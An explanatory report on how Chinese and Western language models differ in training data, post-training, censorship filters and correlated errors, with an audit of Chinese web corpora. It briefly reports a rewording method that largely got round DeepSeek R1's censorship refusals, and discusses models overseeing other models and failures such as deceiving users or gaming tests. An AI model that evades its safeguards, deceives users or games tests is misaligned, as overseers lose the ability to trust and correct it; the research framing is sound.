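# Chinese-language web data, state content rules, and how far Chinese and Western language models differ

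## How a language model gets its knowledge and its values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on such models. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest ones. Chinese developers train their models on Chinese-language web pages and domestic collections, along with much of the English-language web that Western developers also use. Their public services must meet state content rules. People disagree about whether this data and these rules produce models that really differ, or much the same model with some forbidden subjects. This matters because developers and users now rely on one model to check another's output. "Chinese" and "Western" here refer to where a developer is based (mainland China, or North America and Europe), not to the language of the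 prompt.

Three things shape a model's answers. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, mostly determines what the model knows. Post-training, a later round on chosen examples and rewards, shapes what it tends to say. A service filter, which is software around the running model, controls what the user sees. Ball and Hackemann (2026) divide the methods of controlling a model in nearly the same way in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They call changes at pretraining fundamental, changes at post-training persistent, and changes to the running service superficial. Fundamental changes are the most expensive and difficult to make, and superficial changes are the least.

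### Pretraining

Developers start with a corpus, a very large collection of text, and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce the penalty.

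A language model learns facts by learning to predict text, without anyone entering them one by one. It "knows" that Paris is the capital of France because the weights that best predict its training text also make "Paris" the likely next word after "The capital of France is". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as a lossy and biased compression of the training text. For example, if most of the newspapers in that text call a protest a riot, the model becomes more likely to use the word "riot", although no one set out to teach it a political view.

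Removing text before pretraining should therefore remove knowledge, and researchers have tried this for safety reasons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they trained models on about 500 billion tokens after a blocklist removed 8.42% of the documents, to build safeguards that later tampering could not easily undo. It is hard to remove all of the targeted text and nothing else. The filter in *DETER* (2026), which its designers set to catch as much medical text as possible, removed 99% of the medical documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical (a precision of 0.45). The same paper cites earlier work in which a model's understanding of a filtered field improved quickly when the filter missed even a few documents.

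Removing a single historical event from training data is easier than removing all of medicine. Ball and Hackemann point out that keyword lists and blocked domains can remove particular facts or events fairly simply, but removing a viewpoint requires a trained classifier because no single word marks it.

### Post-training

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant in two main ways. In supervised instruction tuning, they train it further on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model is trained to predict which they will prefer. Further training then makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers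 replace much of the human comparison with written principles.

The people who write the examples, pick the raters or draft the principles steer the result. Ball and Hackemann argue that the procedure works the same way whatever its purpose, so the training that produces a refusal (an answer that declines to give the requested information) to a question about bomb-making can also produce one to a question about a massacre.

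Lin argues that post-training is not a detachable layer, because it alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Lin adds that the model was not neutral before post-training either, because the pretraining text already carried norms and omissions. Still, post-training often leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on more than 10,000 prompts that trigger censorship and found that a simple rewording method largely got round the refusals. It also examined distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, and found that R1's censorship passed to the new models, but imperfectly.

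As a first approximation, a language model gets its knowledge from pretraining and its dispositions from post-training. But post-training can also teach facts, and pretraining instils some dispositions.

### The service filter

Most people use language models only through products, in which other software may inspect the prompt before the model receives it and the answer before (or shortly after) the user sees it. Such a filter can block or replace text without changing the model's weights, and the operator can alter the filter quickly.

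Users can sometimes see the filter remove an answer that the chatbot has already begun to display. When DW, the German broadcaster, asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the Tiananmen incident, the chatbot began a reply in both Chinese and English, then stopped and replaced it with "Let's talk about something else." Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a user's screen recording in which text about the "Tank Man" photograph appears and is then replaced by an error message. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace a finished answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

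The system prompt and retrieval also affect a chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Retrieval adds search results to the model's input, so a chatbot with web search can state facts that its weights do not hold. Anyone testing what the model itself contains has to switch search off first.

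### One question and three routes to silence

In June 1989 Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese authorities censor public mention of it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" and gets no account of the killings.

A chatbot may fail to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The developer may have removed every document about the protests before pretraining. The model then has no facts to draw on, and might describe the size of the square or state that it has no information. In that case, someone has to supply the facts. Alternatively, the documents may have stayed in the corpus, and post-training may have rewarded a polite refusal. The facts are then in the weights, but the model is disposed not to state them. Rewording the question or retraining the model may get past the refusal.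 The model may also have written a full account that a filter then deleted. Only in this case does running the model without its filter solve the problem.

The evidence suggests that ignorance alone does not explain how the well-known Chinese models respond to politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax refuse, deflect or state falsehoods on subjects such as Tiananmen but sometimes answer, which would be hard to explain if their weights held no knowledge of these subjects. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared models that all detected the same political content internally and found very different outputs, including refusals to answer a plain question about Tiananmen, so recognising a subject evidently does not determine what a model says about it.

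Retraining experiments are harder to interpret. Lin describes groups that trained R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, after which it refused less. That training may have taught R1 the facts as well as reducing its refusals. Lin also describes researchers who removed the weights most associated with censorship. This is better evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because removing weights doesn't add facts.

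### Open weights and the main developers

Such experiments require access to the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders see only what the service returns, so they cannot easily tell whether the model was trained to refuse or a separate filter blocked its answer.

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can remove the filter from such a model and probe its weights, but they still have to infer what was in its training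 data.

In late 2026 the main Chinese developers are Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. All of them have released open weights, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which reports on a Stanford analysis. The main Western developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), Meta (Muse) and France's Mistral. The American companies keep their strongest models closed.

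American companies also release open-weight models, so the split between open and closed models only partly follows national lines. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss, in 2025. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) reports that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, days after it unveiled Muse Wonder, a stronger, closed model. Amazon released its first open-weight model in December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

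### Different answers, different values, different errors

"Diversity" between models can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The most visible difference is in the answers two models give to the same question. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted outright refusals, which they call hard censorship, and answers that left out or played down key facts, which they call soft censorship. They found both kinds across the models, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

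A difference in values would appear as a consistent leaning across many questions that no rule forbids, such as how much weight a grown child's wishes should have against the parents'. We can learn almost nothing about it from one refusal, because a filter can cause a refusal without changing the model. If two services run the same model and only one has a filter, they will give different answers on Tiananmen, but the model's leanings on other questions will be identical.

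Models can also differ in their errors, meaning that they go wrong on different cases, whether the case is a sum, a medical question or a piece of buggy code. Two models can disagree sharply about Taiwan and still make the same mistake in the same proof, or share an outlook but have different gaps in their knowledge. When one model is used to check another, the difference in errors is what matters, because the second model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one.

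### How often two models fail together

The chance that both models fail on a case is

P(both) = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of cases on which the first and second models fail, and r is the correlation between their failures. When r = 0, knowing that one model failed on a case doesn't help predict whether the other did. The models tend to fail on the same cases when r is positive and on different cases when r is negative.

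The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If each model gets a score of 1 when it fails and 0 when it succeeds, the average product of the two scores is P(both). If the failures were independent, that average would be p1·p2. The second term is the covariance, which equals r times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

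If each model fails 10% of the time, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.09. Both models fail together in 1% of cases at r = 0, and in 5.5% of cases at r = 0.5 (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055).

| Correlation r | Both fail | Share of the first model's failures that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
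| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A less accurate model can be the better checker if its failures are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose the first model fails 10% of the time and the second fails 20%, with a correlation of only 0.1 between their failures. Both then fail in 3.2% of cases, so the second model avoids 68% of the first one's failures. A second model as accurate as the first, with a correlation of 0.5, would avoid only 45%. However, the less accurate checker raises more false alarms, because it is wrong where the first model was right in 16.8% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the more accurate one.

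When two models disagree, someone still has to work out which is right, but the disagreement at least warns of an error, even if both are wrong. There is no such warning when both give the same wrong answer, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both err on a multiple-choice question. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to use a foreign model as a checker. It was also higher between models that were individually more accurate, which suggests that the benefit may shrink as Chinese and Western models improve.

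Models from different companies can make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These correlations reflect the size and direction of errors in probability forecasts, so they cannot be used as r in the formula above, which covers only success or failure. In addition, all three models come from American developers.

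## Three views of how far the models differ

There are three main views of how much Chinese and Western models differ. According to the diversity view, the two groups have different values and different blind spots, meaning subjects on which a model lacks knowledge or doesn't state what it knows. These differences are useful to anyone who wants independent systems. According to the compliance view, the difference is a layer of political obedience over shared knowledge and methods. According to the open-web view, text that the Chinese state controls reaches both groups, so the developer's country matters less than it seems. Most researchers who argue for parts of these views don't fully accept any of them.

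### The diversity view

1. No language model is neutral. Developers choose the training text, the example answers and the subjects to refuse, and those choices carry a view of how society should work.
2. Chinese and Western developers choose differently, because they draw on different text and answer to different rules.
3. Their models therefore differ in values and in blind spots.
4. By consulting a model with different blind spots, a user can notice what the first one left out.

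Conclusion: Chinese and Western models together come closer to giving independent opinions than either group does alone.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) come closest to this view in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked models to describe political figures and found that the favourability of the descriptions varied with the developer's region as well as the language of the prompt. They conclude that the text available in each language cannot fully explain the differences, and that developers' design choices also matter.

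They argue for diversity on the grounds that neutrality is a culturally defined idea. If nobody can build a neutral model, the best remedy for one model's slant is to have others that lean differently. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs openly competing viewpoints, and write that the diversity they found would count as healthy by her standard. They worry that if one or a few models dominate part of a society, the texts people read there will drift towards those models' outlook. They therefore suggest that regulators work to prevent monopolies and that governments may want to support home-grown models.

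However, Buyl and colleagues are concerned with public debate rather than catching errors. They expect the choice of model to matter less in technical fields such as engineering. They did not try to identify what causes the differences. They also found clear differences within each country, for example between Alibaba's model and Baidu's, so models differ by more than their developer's nationality.

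Yann LeCun, formerly chief scientist of Meta's AI research laboratory, accepts the premises but thinks two national groups are too few. In a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, published in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system and that people need many different assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that each assistant comes from a slightly different culture and none can truly speak the truth. He considers it very dangerous for culture and democracy if everyone's information passes through the proprietary systems of a handful of American and Chinese companies.

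LeCun's alternative is Project Tapestry, in which partners in many countries would train one large model together. They would exchange the model's parameters but keep their data private, and each could then retrain the finished model for its own population. LeCun evidently believes that models retrained from a common base can have a wide range of values. Even if he is right, these models could still share many errors, as models with the same base architecture tend to.

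Researchers more often assume than argue that different models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* says that researchers often have one company's model grade another's so that the grader does not favour its own output. It adds that much of the literature assumes this mixing helps without measuring how different the models are.

### The compliance view

1. Chinese and Western developers train on much of the same web text, so their models know many of the same things.
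2. They also use the same methods of pretraining and post-training.
3. Chinese content rules change what a model says about a limited range of political subjects and leave most other behaviour alone.
4. The failures that matter for safety, such as deceiving a user or gaming a test, come from the shared text and methods.

Chinese and Western models will tend to fail in the same ways where safety is at stake, however differently they answer questions about Tiananmen.

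No author seems to argue for all of this, but researchers who study shared errors support one part, and researchers who study censorship support another.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They see this as a safety problem because people find it harder to spot more capable models' mistakes and so may rely more on other models, which may miss the same mistakes. They also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, so using a judge from another company does not guarantee fair marks.

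*Correlated Errors* found that accurate models tend to make the same errors even when their companies and architectures differ. Defenders of the compliance view can argue that the same may be true of models from different countries, including China. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it, since both look for shared errors across developers without separating Chinese models from Western ones. A change of country may also change the training text and the rules, which a change from one American company to another does not.

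The evidence on errors also comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and shared mistakes on these are not enough to show that models share alignment failures (behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend). Two models that choose the same wrong answer in a chemistry test will not necessarily deceive users in the same circumstances. The wrong answer may come from a missing fact, whereas a model that deceives a user may have the correct information.

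Censorship research supports this view more directly. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that the gap between Chinese models and others shrinks as questions become less sensitive, as we would expect if compliance were a layer confined to certain subjects. According to the paper, this evidence is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the gap. The Chinese models also refused political questions more often and gave more inaccurate answers to them, so censorship may also affect the answers a user does get.

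Researchers who study shared errors agree with the diversity view that independent models would be valuable, but they doubt that a model is independent just because a different developer built it. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learns more from a weaker model's answers when the two make different mistakes, and they want developers to measure and correct for similarity.

### The open-web view

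1. Developers everywhere collect much of their training text in bulk from the open web.
2. States that control their media shape that text, by removing criticism and by publishing large amounts of approved material.
3. Other sites copy the approved material, so its origin becomes hard to see.
4. Models pick up its slant, particularly in the language in which the state publishes.

The Chinese state influences Western models as well as Chinese ones, so the developer's country is less useful for predicting a model's answers than it seems.

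Yang and Roberts (2023) make an early version of this argument in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. They write that censorship and propaganda make the available data more uniform, which can influence AI built in democracies. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) explains that most Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so anyone who wants a model to work well in Chinese has to rely largely on text from a web that the Chinese government manages.

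Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *State media control influences large language models*, where they report finding traces of Chinese state media in Western models. Waight told Rediff, in *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), that AI "learns from information environments that have already been shaped by institutions and power". In the paper, Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often leave their articles free to read, while independent news organisations charge for theirs or, like the *New York Times*, sue to stop AI companies from using them without payment. A developer who collects whatever is easy to get may therefore unintentionally collect too much state media. The resulting model can then present a government's message to users without any sign of its source.

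Waight and colleagues support all four premises, but they do not claim that the developer's country matters less. They treat state influence through training text as adding to direct regulation, which they think has received most of the attention. The commercial models in their main experiments come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those experiments cannot show how a Chinese developer's models compare. They accept that each piece of their evidence could have other explanations, and base their case on all of it together.

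*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that the developer's origin made more difference than the language of the prompt. This need not contradict the open-web view, because the study counted refusals and measured the length and accuracy of answers, while Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were to the government. State media could make both groups of models more favourable to Beijing even if only the Chinese ones often refuse to answer.

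Yang notes that authoritarian governments can collect material from abroad that their censors have removed at home, and use it to train better censorship tools. Chinese developers who collect foreign web text may likewise acquire facts that the domestic web lacks. This would support the compliance view's claim that the two groups of models share most of their knowledge.

### What each view predicts

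The three views are partly compatible. State media could slant both groups of models, and Chinese rules could add refusals to one of them, while both went on making the same mistakes. But the views give different predictions for some tests:

| Test | Diversity view | Compliance view | Open-web view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about values that Chinese content rules do not cover | Answers divide by the developer's country | Answers do not divide by country | Any division follows the language of the question |
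| Remove a Chinese model's refusals without teaching it new facts | Its own leanings and gaps in knowledge remain | It answers much as a Western model would | It keeps a pro-government slant in Chinese, which Western models share |
| Ask a Western model about Chinese leaders in Chinese, then in English | The outlook stays mostly Western in both | The answers are similar, because its developer does not follow Chinese rules | The answers in Chinese are more favourable |
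| Compare errors on subjects outside politics | Models from different countries share fewer errors than models from the same country | They share about as many | No prediction |

To support the diversity view, researchers have to compare models of similar accuracy and show that Chinese models differ more from Western models than models within each group differ from one another. A difference between one Chinese model and one Western model isn't enough, because two American models may differ just as much.

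Under the open-web view, Waight and colleagues also expect state influence to be strongest where an institution publishes a great deal of consistently worded text in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A Western model should therefore show less of the slant when answering in English. However, a company could hide this difference by translating every question before the model answers it. State media would still influence the model, but comparing its answers across languages would no longer reveal that.

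### The questions that divide them

The compliance view depends on the two groups of models sharing much of their training text. The diversity view could still be right if they do, but only if the remaining text has a large effect or later training creates the differences. For the open-web view, the total overlap matters little, as long as enough Chinese state text gets into Western training data to affect the answers.

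The source of the political divergence affects which view is better supported. If it comes from gaps in the pretraining text, the models differ in what they know, which would favour the diversity view. A service filter, or post-training that only teaches refusals, would favour the compliance view.

Disagreement between models about Xi Jinping fits all three views, because content rules or state media could produce it without affecting anything else. Consistent differences on subjects outside politics, such as family duty or personal freedom, would be much better evidence for the diversity view, provided that they depend on the developer's country and not just on the language of the question.

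Chinese and Western models could differ in values and still fail on the same cases. If they do, adding a Chinese model may give users a wider range of opinions but will do little to catch a Western model's failures.

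## Chinese-language web text as training data

Chinese makes up a small part of the web text that anyone can download in bulk. The largest public source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month. Zhang, Tang and colleagues estimated from the archive's language labels that about 45% of a crawl is English and 5% is Chinese (*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, 2026). That comes to roughly 9 terabytes of English text and 1 terabyte of Chinese.

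Chinese and Western developers can both download those Chinese pages. Their models could still learn different things from Chinese text, because developers filter the pages differently and some can add text from Chinese websites and apps that outsiders find hard to collect.

### The open Chinese corpora

Turning raw web pages into usable training text takes a lot of computing and checking, so many developers start from corpora that someone else has cleaned. These are the main Chinese ones:

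| Corpus | Publisher | Public size | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WuDao (2021) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 200 GB, from a corpus of about 3 TB | Chinese web pages |
| WanJuan (2023) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Over 1 TB, about half of it Chinese | Web pages, encyclopedias, books, patents, textbooks, exam questions |
| SkyPile (2023) | Skywork, a company project | 620 GB | 233 million Chinese web pages |
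| ChineseWebText (2023) | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1.42 TB | Nine Common Crawl snapshots |
| MAP-CC (2024) | M-A-P, a research community | About 800 billion tokens | Common Crawl, encyclopedias, papers, books |
| CCI3-HQ (2024) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | About 500 GB | Chinese websites that the publisher considers trustworthy |

The Beijing Academy, the Shanghai laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all state-backed, prepared much of the Chinese text that developers can freely download. State backing doesn't in itself make the text propaganda. ChineseWebText, for example, comes from the same Common Crawl pages that Western developers use, so any difference comes from how the pages were filtered.

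Open corpora have grown quickly. *CLUECorpus2020* (2020) introduced a 100 GB collection when few large Chinese corpora existed. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CCI3 that contains 5.2 TB of Chinese web text. But open corpora show only part of what commercial models learn from. According to *Skywork* (2023), the full SkyPile corpus has more than 6 trillion tokens in Chinese and English, of which the company released about 150 billion, or 2.5%. *MindLLM* (2023) reports that the public version of WuDao and another dataset were not enough to train its small model, so the developers collected about 1.8 TB of their own.

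The open corpora also overlap, because newer ones reuse older ones. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) merges and refilters WuDao, WanJuan, SkyPile, MAP-CC, the first ChineseWebText and others into a 3.8 TB corpus. CCI4.0 (Liu and colleagues) combines more than ten existing datasets, including the Chinese parts of multilingual collections. A Chinese model can also learn Chinese from text that a Western team selected. *ChuXin* (2024) describes a model trained partly on SkyPile and MAP-CC and partly on the Chinese sections of OSCAR and CulturaX, which European and American researchers assembled.

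### Text on domestic platforms

Much Chinese writing is on domestic platforms. The company that runs a platform can read its own database, while everyone else has to collect pages one at a time, sometimes from behind a login.

Baidu's papers give the clearest account of a company training models on text from its own platforms. *ERNIE* (2019) lists 51 million sentences from Baidu Baike, its online encyclopedia, 54 million from its discussion forum Tieba and 47 million from Baidu news, compared with 21 million from Chinese Wikipedia. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) describes a 4 TB corpus that adds text from Baidu's self-publishing, question-and-answer and how-to services. Both papers are too old to show what Baidu's current models use.

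At least one company besides Baidu has used Baidu Baike as training data. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), which describes that company's model, lists Baidu Baike and Wikipedia together as 37 GB of the model's raw data.

Less is public about training data at Tencent, which owns the messaging and publishing app WeChat. In its overview of the training data in *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), the company emphasizes quality, preprocessing and synthetic text but names no platform. The overview therefore doesn't show whether Tencent trains its models on WeChat articles or private messages.

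Outsiders have collected at least some text from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. *CLUE* (2020) describes 4.1 million questions and answers collected from Zhihu and similar sites, and 2.5 million articles from about 63,000 sources on an unnamed self-publishing platform. *ChineseWebText* (2023) reports using 124,000 Zhihu texts as examples of good writing. Neither collection shows who can gather text from Zhihu today.

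Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, is a social app with about 300 million monthly users. Academics who study it work with small samples. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) reports using a purpose-built crawler to fetch the top 200 posts for each search term, which yielded 1,157 posts after duplicates were removed. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) reports finding 472 different posts through six searches on a logged-in account. Both studies searched for particular subjects, so an outsider might be able to collect more. Still, the need for a login or a special tool suggests that a general web crawler would miss much of the site. Neither study establishes whether Xiaohongshu trains models on its users' posts.

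If platform owners do train on their own data, Chinese models should know some things that Western models don't, such as local slang or which clinic people recommend. But the same barriers also keep Chinese developers from using one another's data. Baidu's access to Tieba doesn't help Alibaba, so training on platform data would make models differ more by company than by country.

### How much of the text is spam

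Publicly accessible Chinese pages have a different problem, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues call pollution. This is mostly wording from pornography, gambling and video sites. The researchers looked for it in the Chinese text of 11 open corpora and six yearly Common Crawl snapshots.

Reading terabytes of text is too slow, so the researchers began by taking a small sample of each corpus and training a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, on that sample. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the neighbouring units that occur together most often. A phrase that thousands of pages repeat, such as the Chinese for "watch online", becomes a single token. The researchers could therefore find common spam phrases without listing them beforehand.

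Next, the researchers looked up each token with a search engine and gave the results to a language model fine-tuned for this task, which assigned the token to one of six categories: normal content, adult content, online gambling, online gaming, online video or anomalous. The last category holds odd fragments such as "one's own little". The model's labels matched the experts' on 97.32% of held-out tokens. Finally, the researchers counted how often the tokens in each category appeared, treating every category except normal content as pollution.

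Zhang and colleagues checked the sampling by comparing samples with a full corpus. A 0.25% sample recovered 76.83% of the tokens and estimated the category shares with a relative error of 4.25%, and the computation ran 148 times faster.

The percentages below are shares of tokens with at least three Chinese characters, not shares of pages. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so the calculation leaves out much ordinary vocabulary but keeps long, repetitive spam phrases. The share of pages that are spam could be much lower.

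| Corpus | All pollution (%) | Adult | Gambling | Video | Gaming | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38 | 76.10 | 0.56 | 5.02 | 0.16 | 1.53 |
| mC4 | 25.41 | 0.31 | 23.17 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.15 |
| HPLT | 4.95 | 1.95 | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| CulturaX | 3.36 | 0.15 | 2.45 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 1.73 |
| ROOTS | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
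| WanJuan | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| MAP-CC | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| SkyPile | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| CCI3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| WuDao | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

OSCAR, mC4, HPLT, CulturaX and ROOTS are multilingual, and the figures cover only their Chinese portions. The five corpora below 1% all come from projects that collected or filtered Chinese text specifically. The pollution that remains in them is mostly anomalous fragments. The tokens counted as "gaming" pollution are often harmless, such as the name of the popular game *Honor of Kings*.

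Filtering explains much of the range in pollution. OSCAR is published as fairly raw material. CulturaX combines releases of mC4 and OSCAR, the two most polluted corpora in the audit, but its filters reduced pollution to 3.36%. The full version of ChineseWebText has 2.35% pollution, and the stricter version has 0.50%.

For Common Crawl, the researchers took about 10 GB of Chinese text from each February crawl. Pollution was 35.35% in 2021, 61.87% in 2022, 62.90% in 2023, 34.83% in 2024, 38.01% in 2025 and 79.52% in 2026. Adult content made up 68.72% in 2026, while gambling fell from 5.31% in 2021 to 0.21% in 2026. With one crawl per year, it is hard to tell whether the Chinese web changed that much or the crawler visited different sites. Labelling mistakes are a less likely explanation, because when the researchers deliberately changed labels at the classifier's error rate, no yearly total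 moved by more than 1.55 percentage points.

Alibaba funded the audit and employs four of its ten authors. None of the 11 corpora is Alibaba's, so the results cannot show how clean the training text for its Qwen models is.

The audit also cannot show that the Chinese web is more polluted than the English one. The same method found 76,404 suspicious tokens in Chinese and only 413 in English, but the researchers warn against concluding that English data is less polluted. English spam phrases contain spaces, so the tokenizer splits them into separate words that look harmless.

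Chinese spam has reached Western models too. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that many of the longest Chinese tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases from pornography, gambling and scams, and that OpenAI's coding tool Codex sometimes inserted Chinese gambling text into its output. A Western developer that filters its Chinese text lightly may therefore train its model on Chinese data with a higher proportion of spam than a Chinese competitor uses.

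### What the filters leave behind

Training on Chinese web pages requires removing a lot of text. Spammers keep changing their vocabulary, so a fixed list of spam words is not enough. The audit found 106,671 polluted tokens, of which 96% appeared in only one corpus. Some combine words that are harmless on their own. For example, the Chinese terms for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" together form the name of a gambling brand.

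Filters designed for English also work poorly on Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a rule based on a document's word count needs rewriting. *MAP-Neo* (2024) describes checking samples by hand, resetting the thresholds for Chinese, and removing leftover web-page code. A project cleaning dozens of languages can rarely give each one this much attention, which may be why so much gambling text survived in mC4.

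*ChineseWebText* (2023) gives the size of the text after every step, so it is possible to see where the losses occur:

| Step | Text left (GB) |
|---|---|
| Chinese text from nine Common Crawl snapshots | 3,835 |
| Extract the text itself | 3,113 |
| Remove short documents and short lines | 2,991 |
| Remove traditional characters and pages with little Chinese | 1,567 |
| Remove pages with many sensitive words | 1,452 |
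| Remove internally repetitive pages | 1,421 |
| Keep the best 40% by quality score | 600 |

The rule on characters causes the largest loss before quality scoring. It removes 48% of the text that reaches it, which the paper attributes to the many pages in traditional characters. People in Taiwan and Hong Kong write in traditional characters, while mainland China uses simplified ones, so the rule also removes much of the Chinese writing that mainland censors do not control. This may be a side effect, since the developers say they wanted a simplified Chinese dataset. Liu and colleagues avoided this loss by converting traditional characters to simplified ones and keeping the text.

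Political filtering is easier to see in other steps. The sensitive-word list behind ChineseWebText covers sex, gambling, violence, discrimination, drugs and religion. Human reviewers then checked samples of the filtered text, with instructions that good training text should exclude politically sensitive, offensive and sexual statements. If too many samples failed, the developers would adjust their filters and start again. Chinese rules give developers of public AI services a legal reason to screen for political and sexual content together.

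*Steel-LLM* (2025) describes a model trained on the 254,574 Chinese Wikipedia entries that remained after low-quality, sensitive and controversial ones were removed. The full encyclopedia has around a million articles or more, so this version leaves out most of them, but the description doesn't include how many were removed for political reasons.

Quality scoring can also affect which text a corpus keeps. ChineseWebText's scoring model was trained on Wikipedia, books, Zhihu, government reports and Sina, a mainland news site, as examples of good text. For the two recent CCI corpora, the Beijing Academy trained its scoring models on ratings from Chinese language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CCI3.0-HQ*, used Alibaba's Qwen2, and Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. If those models rate politically awkward text as poor, filtering will remove it even without a list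 of banned subjects. Neither CCI paper tests whether this happens.

A multilingual corpus and a Chinese-specific one can thus start from the same crawl and end up with different text. The multilingual one is likely to contain more spam, and perhaps more writing from Taiwan and Hong Kong. It is still subject to official influence, since Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus. Zhang and colleagues' audit can't show how the two kinds of corpus differ politically, because they classified single tokens and political slant depends on whole sentences.

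### Text that censorship removed

Chinese censorship also reduces the amount of text available before any developer filters it. Censors delete posts, the authorities close websites, and people avoid writing about subjects that could get them into trouble. Neither Chinese nor Western developers can get a page that disappears before a crawler reaches it, but an old Common Crawl snapshot may still hold a copy of one that disappears later. The total loss is hard to estimate because nobody can count the articles people decided not to write.

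*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) was an early demonstration that such censorship affects models trained on the remaining text. The paper compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia, which the Chinese government has blocked completely since May 2015. Wikipedia lets editors stay anonymous and publishes their changes at once, while Baike requires them to register their real names and Baidu reviews each change before publication. For sensitive subjects such as national leaders, Baike accepts only government media as sources.

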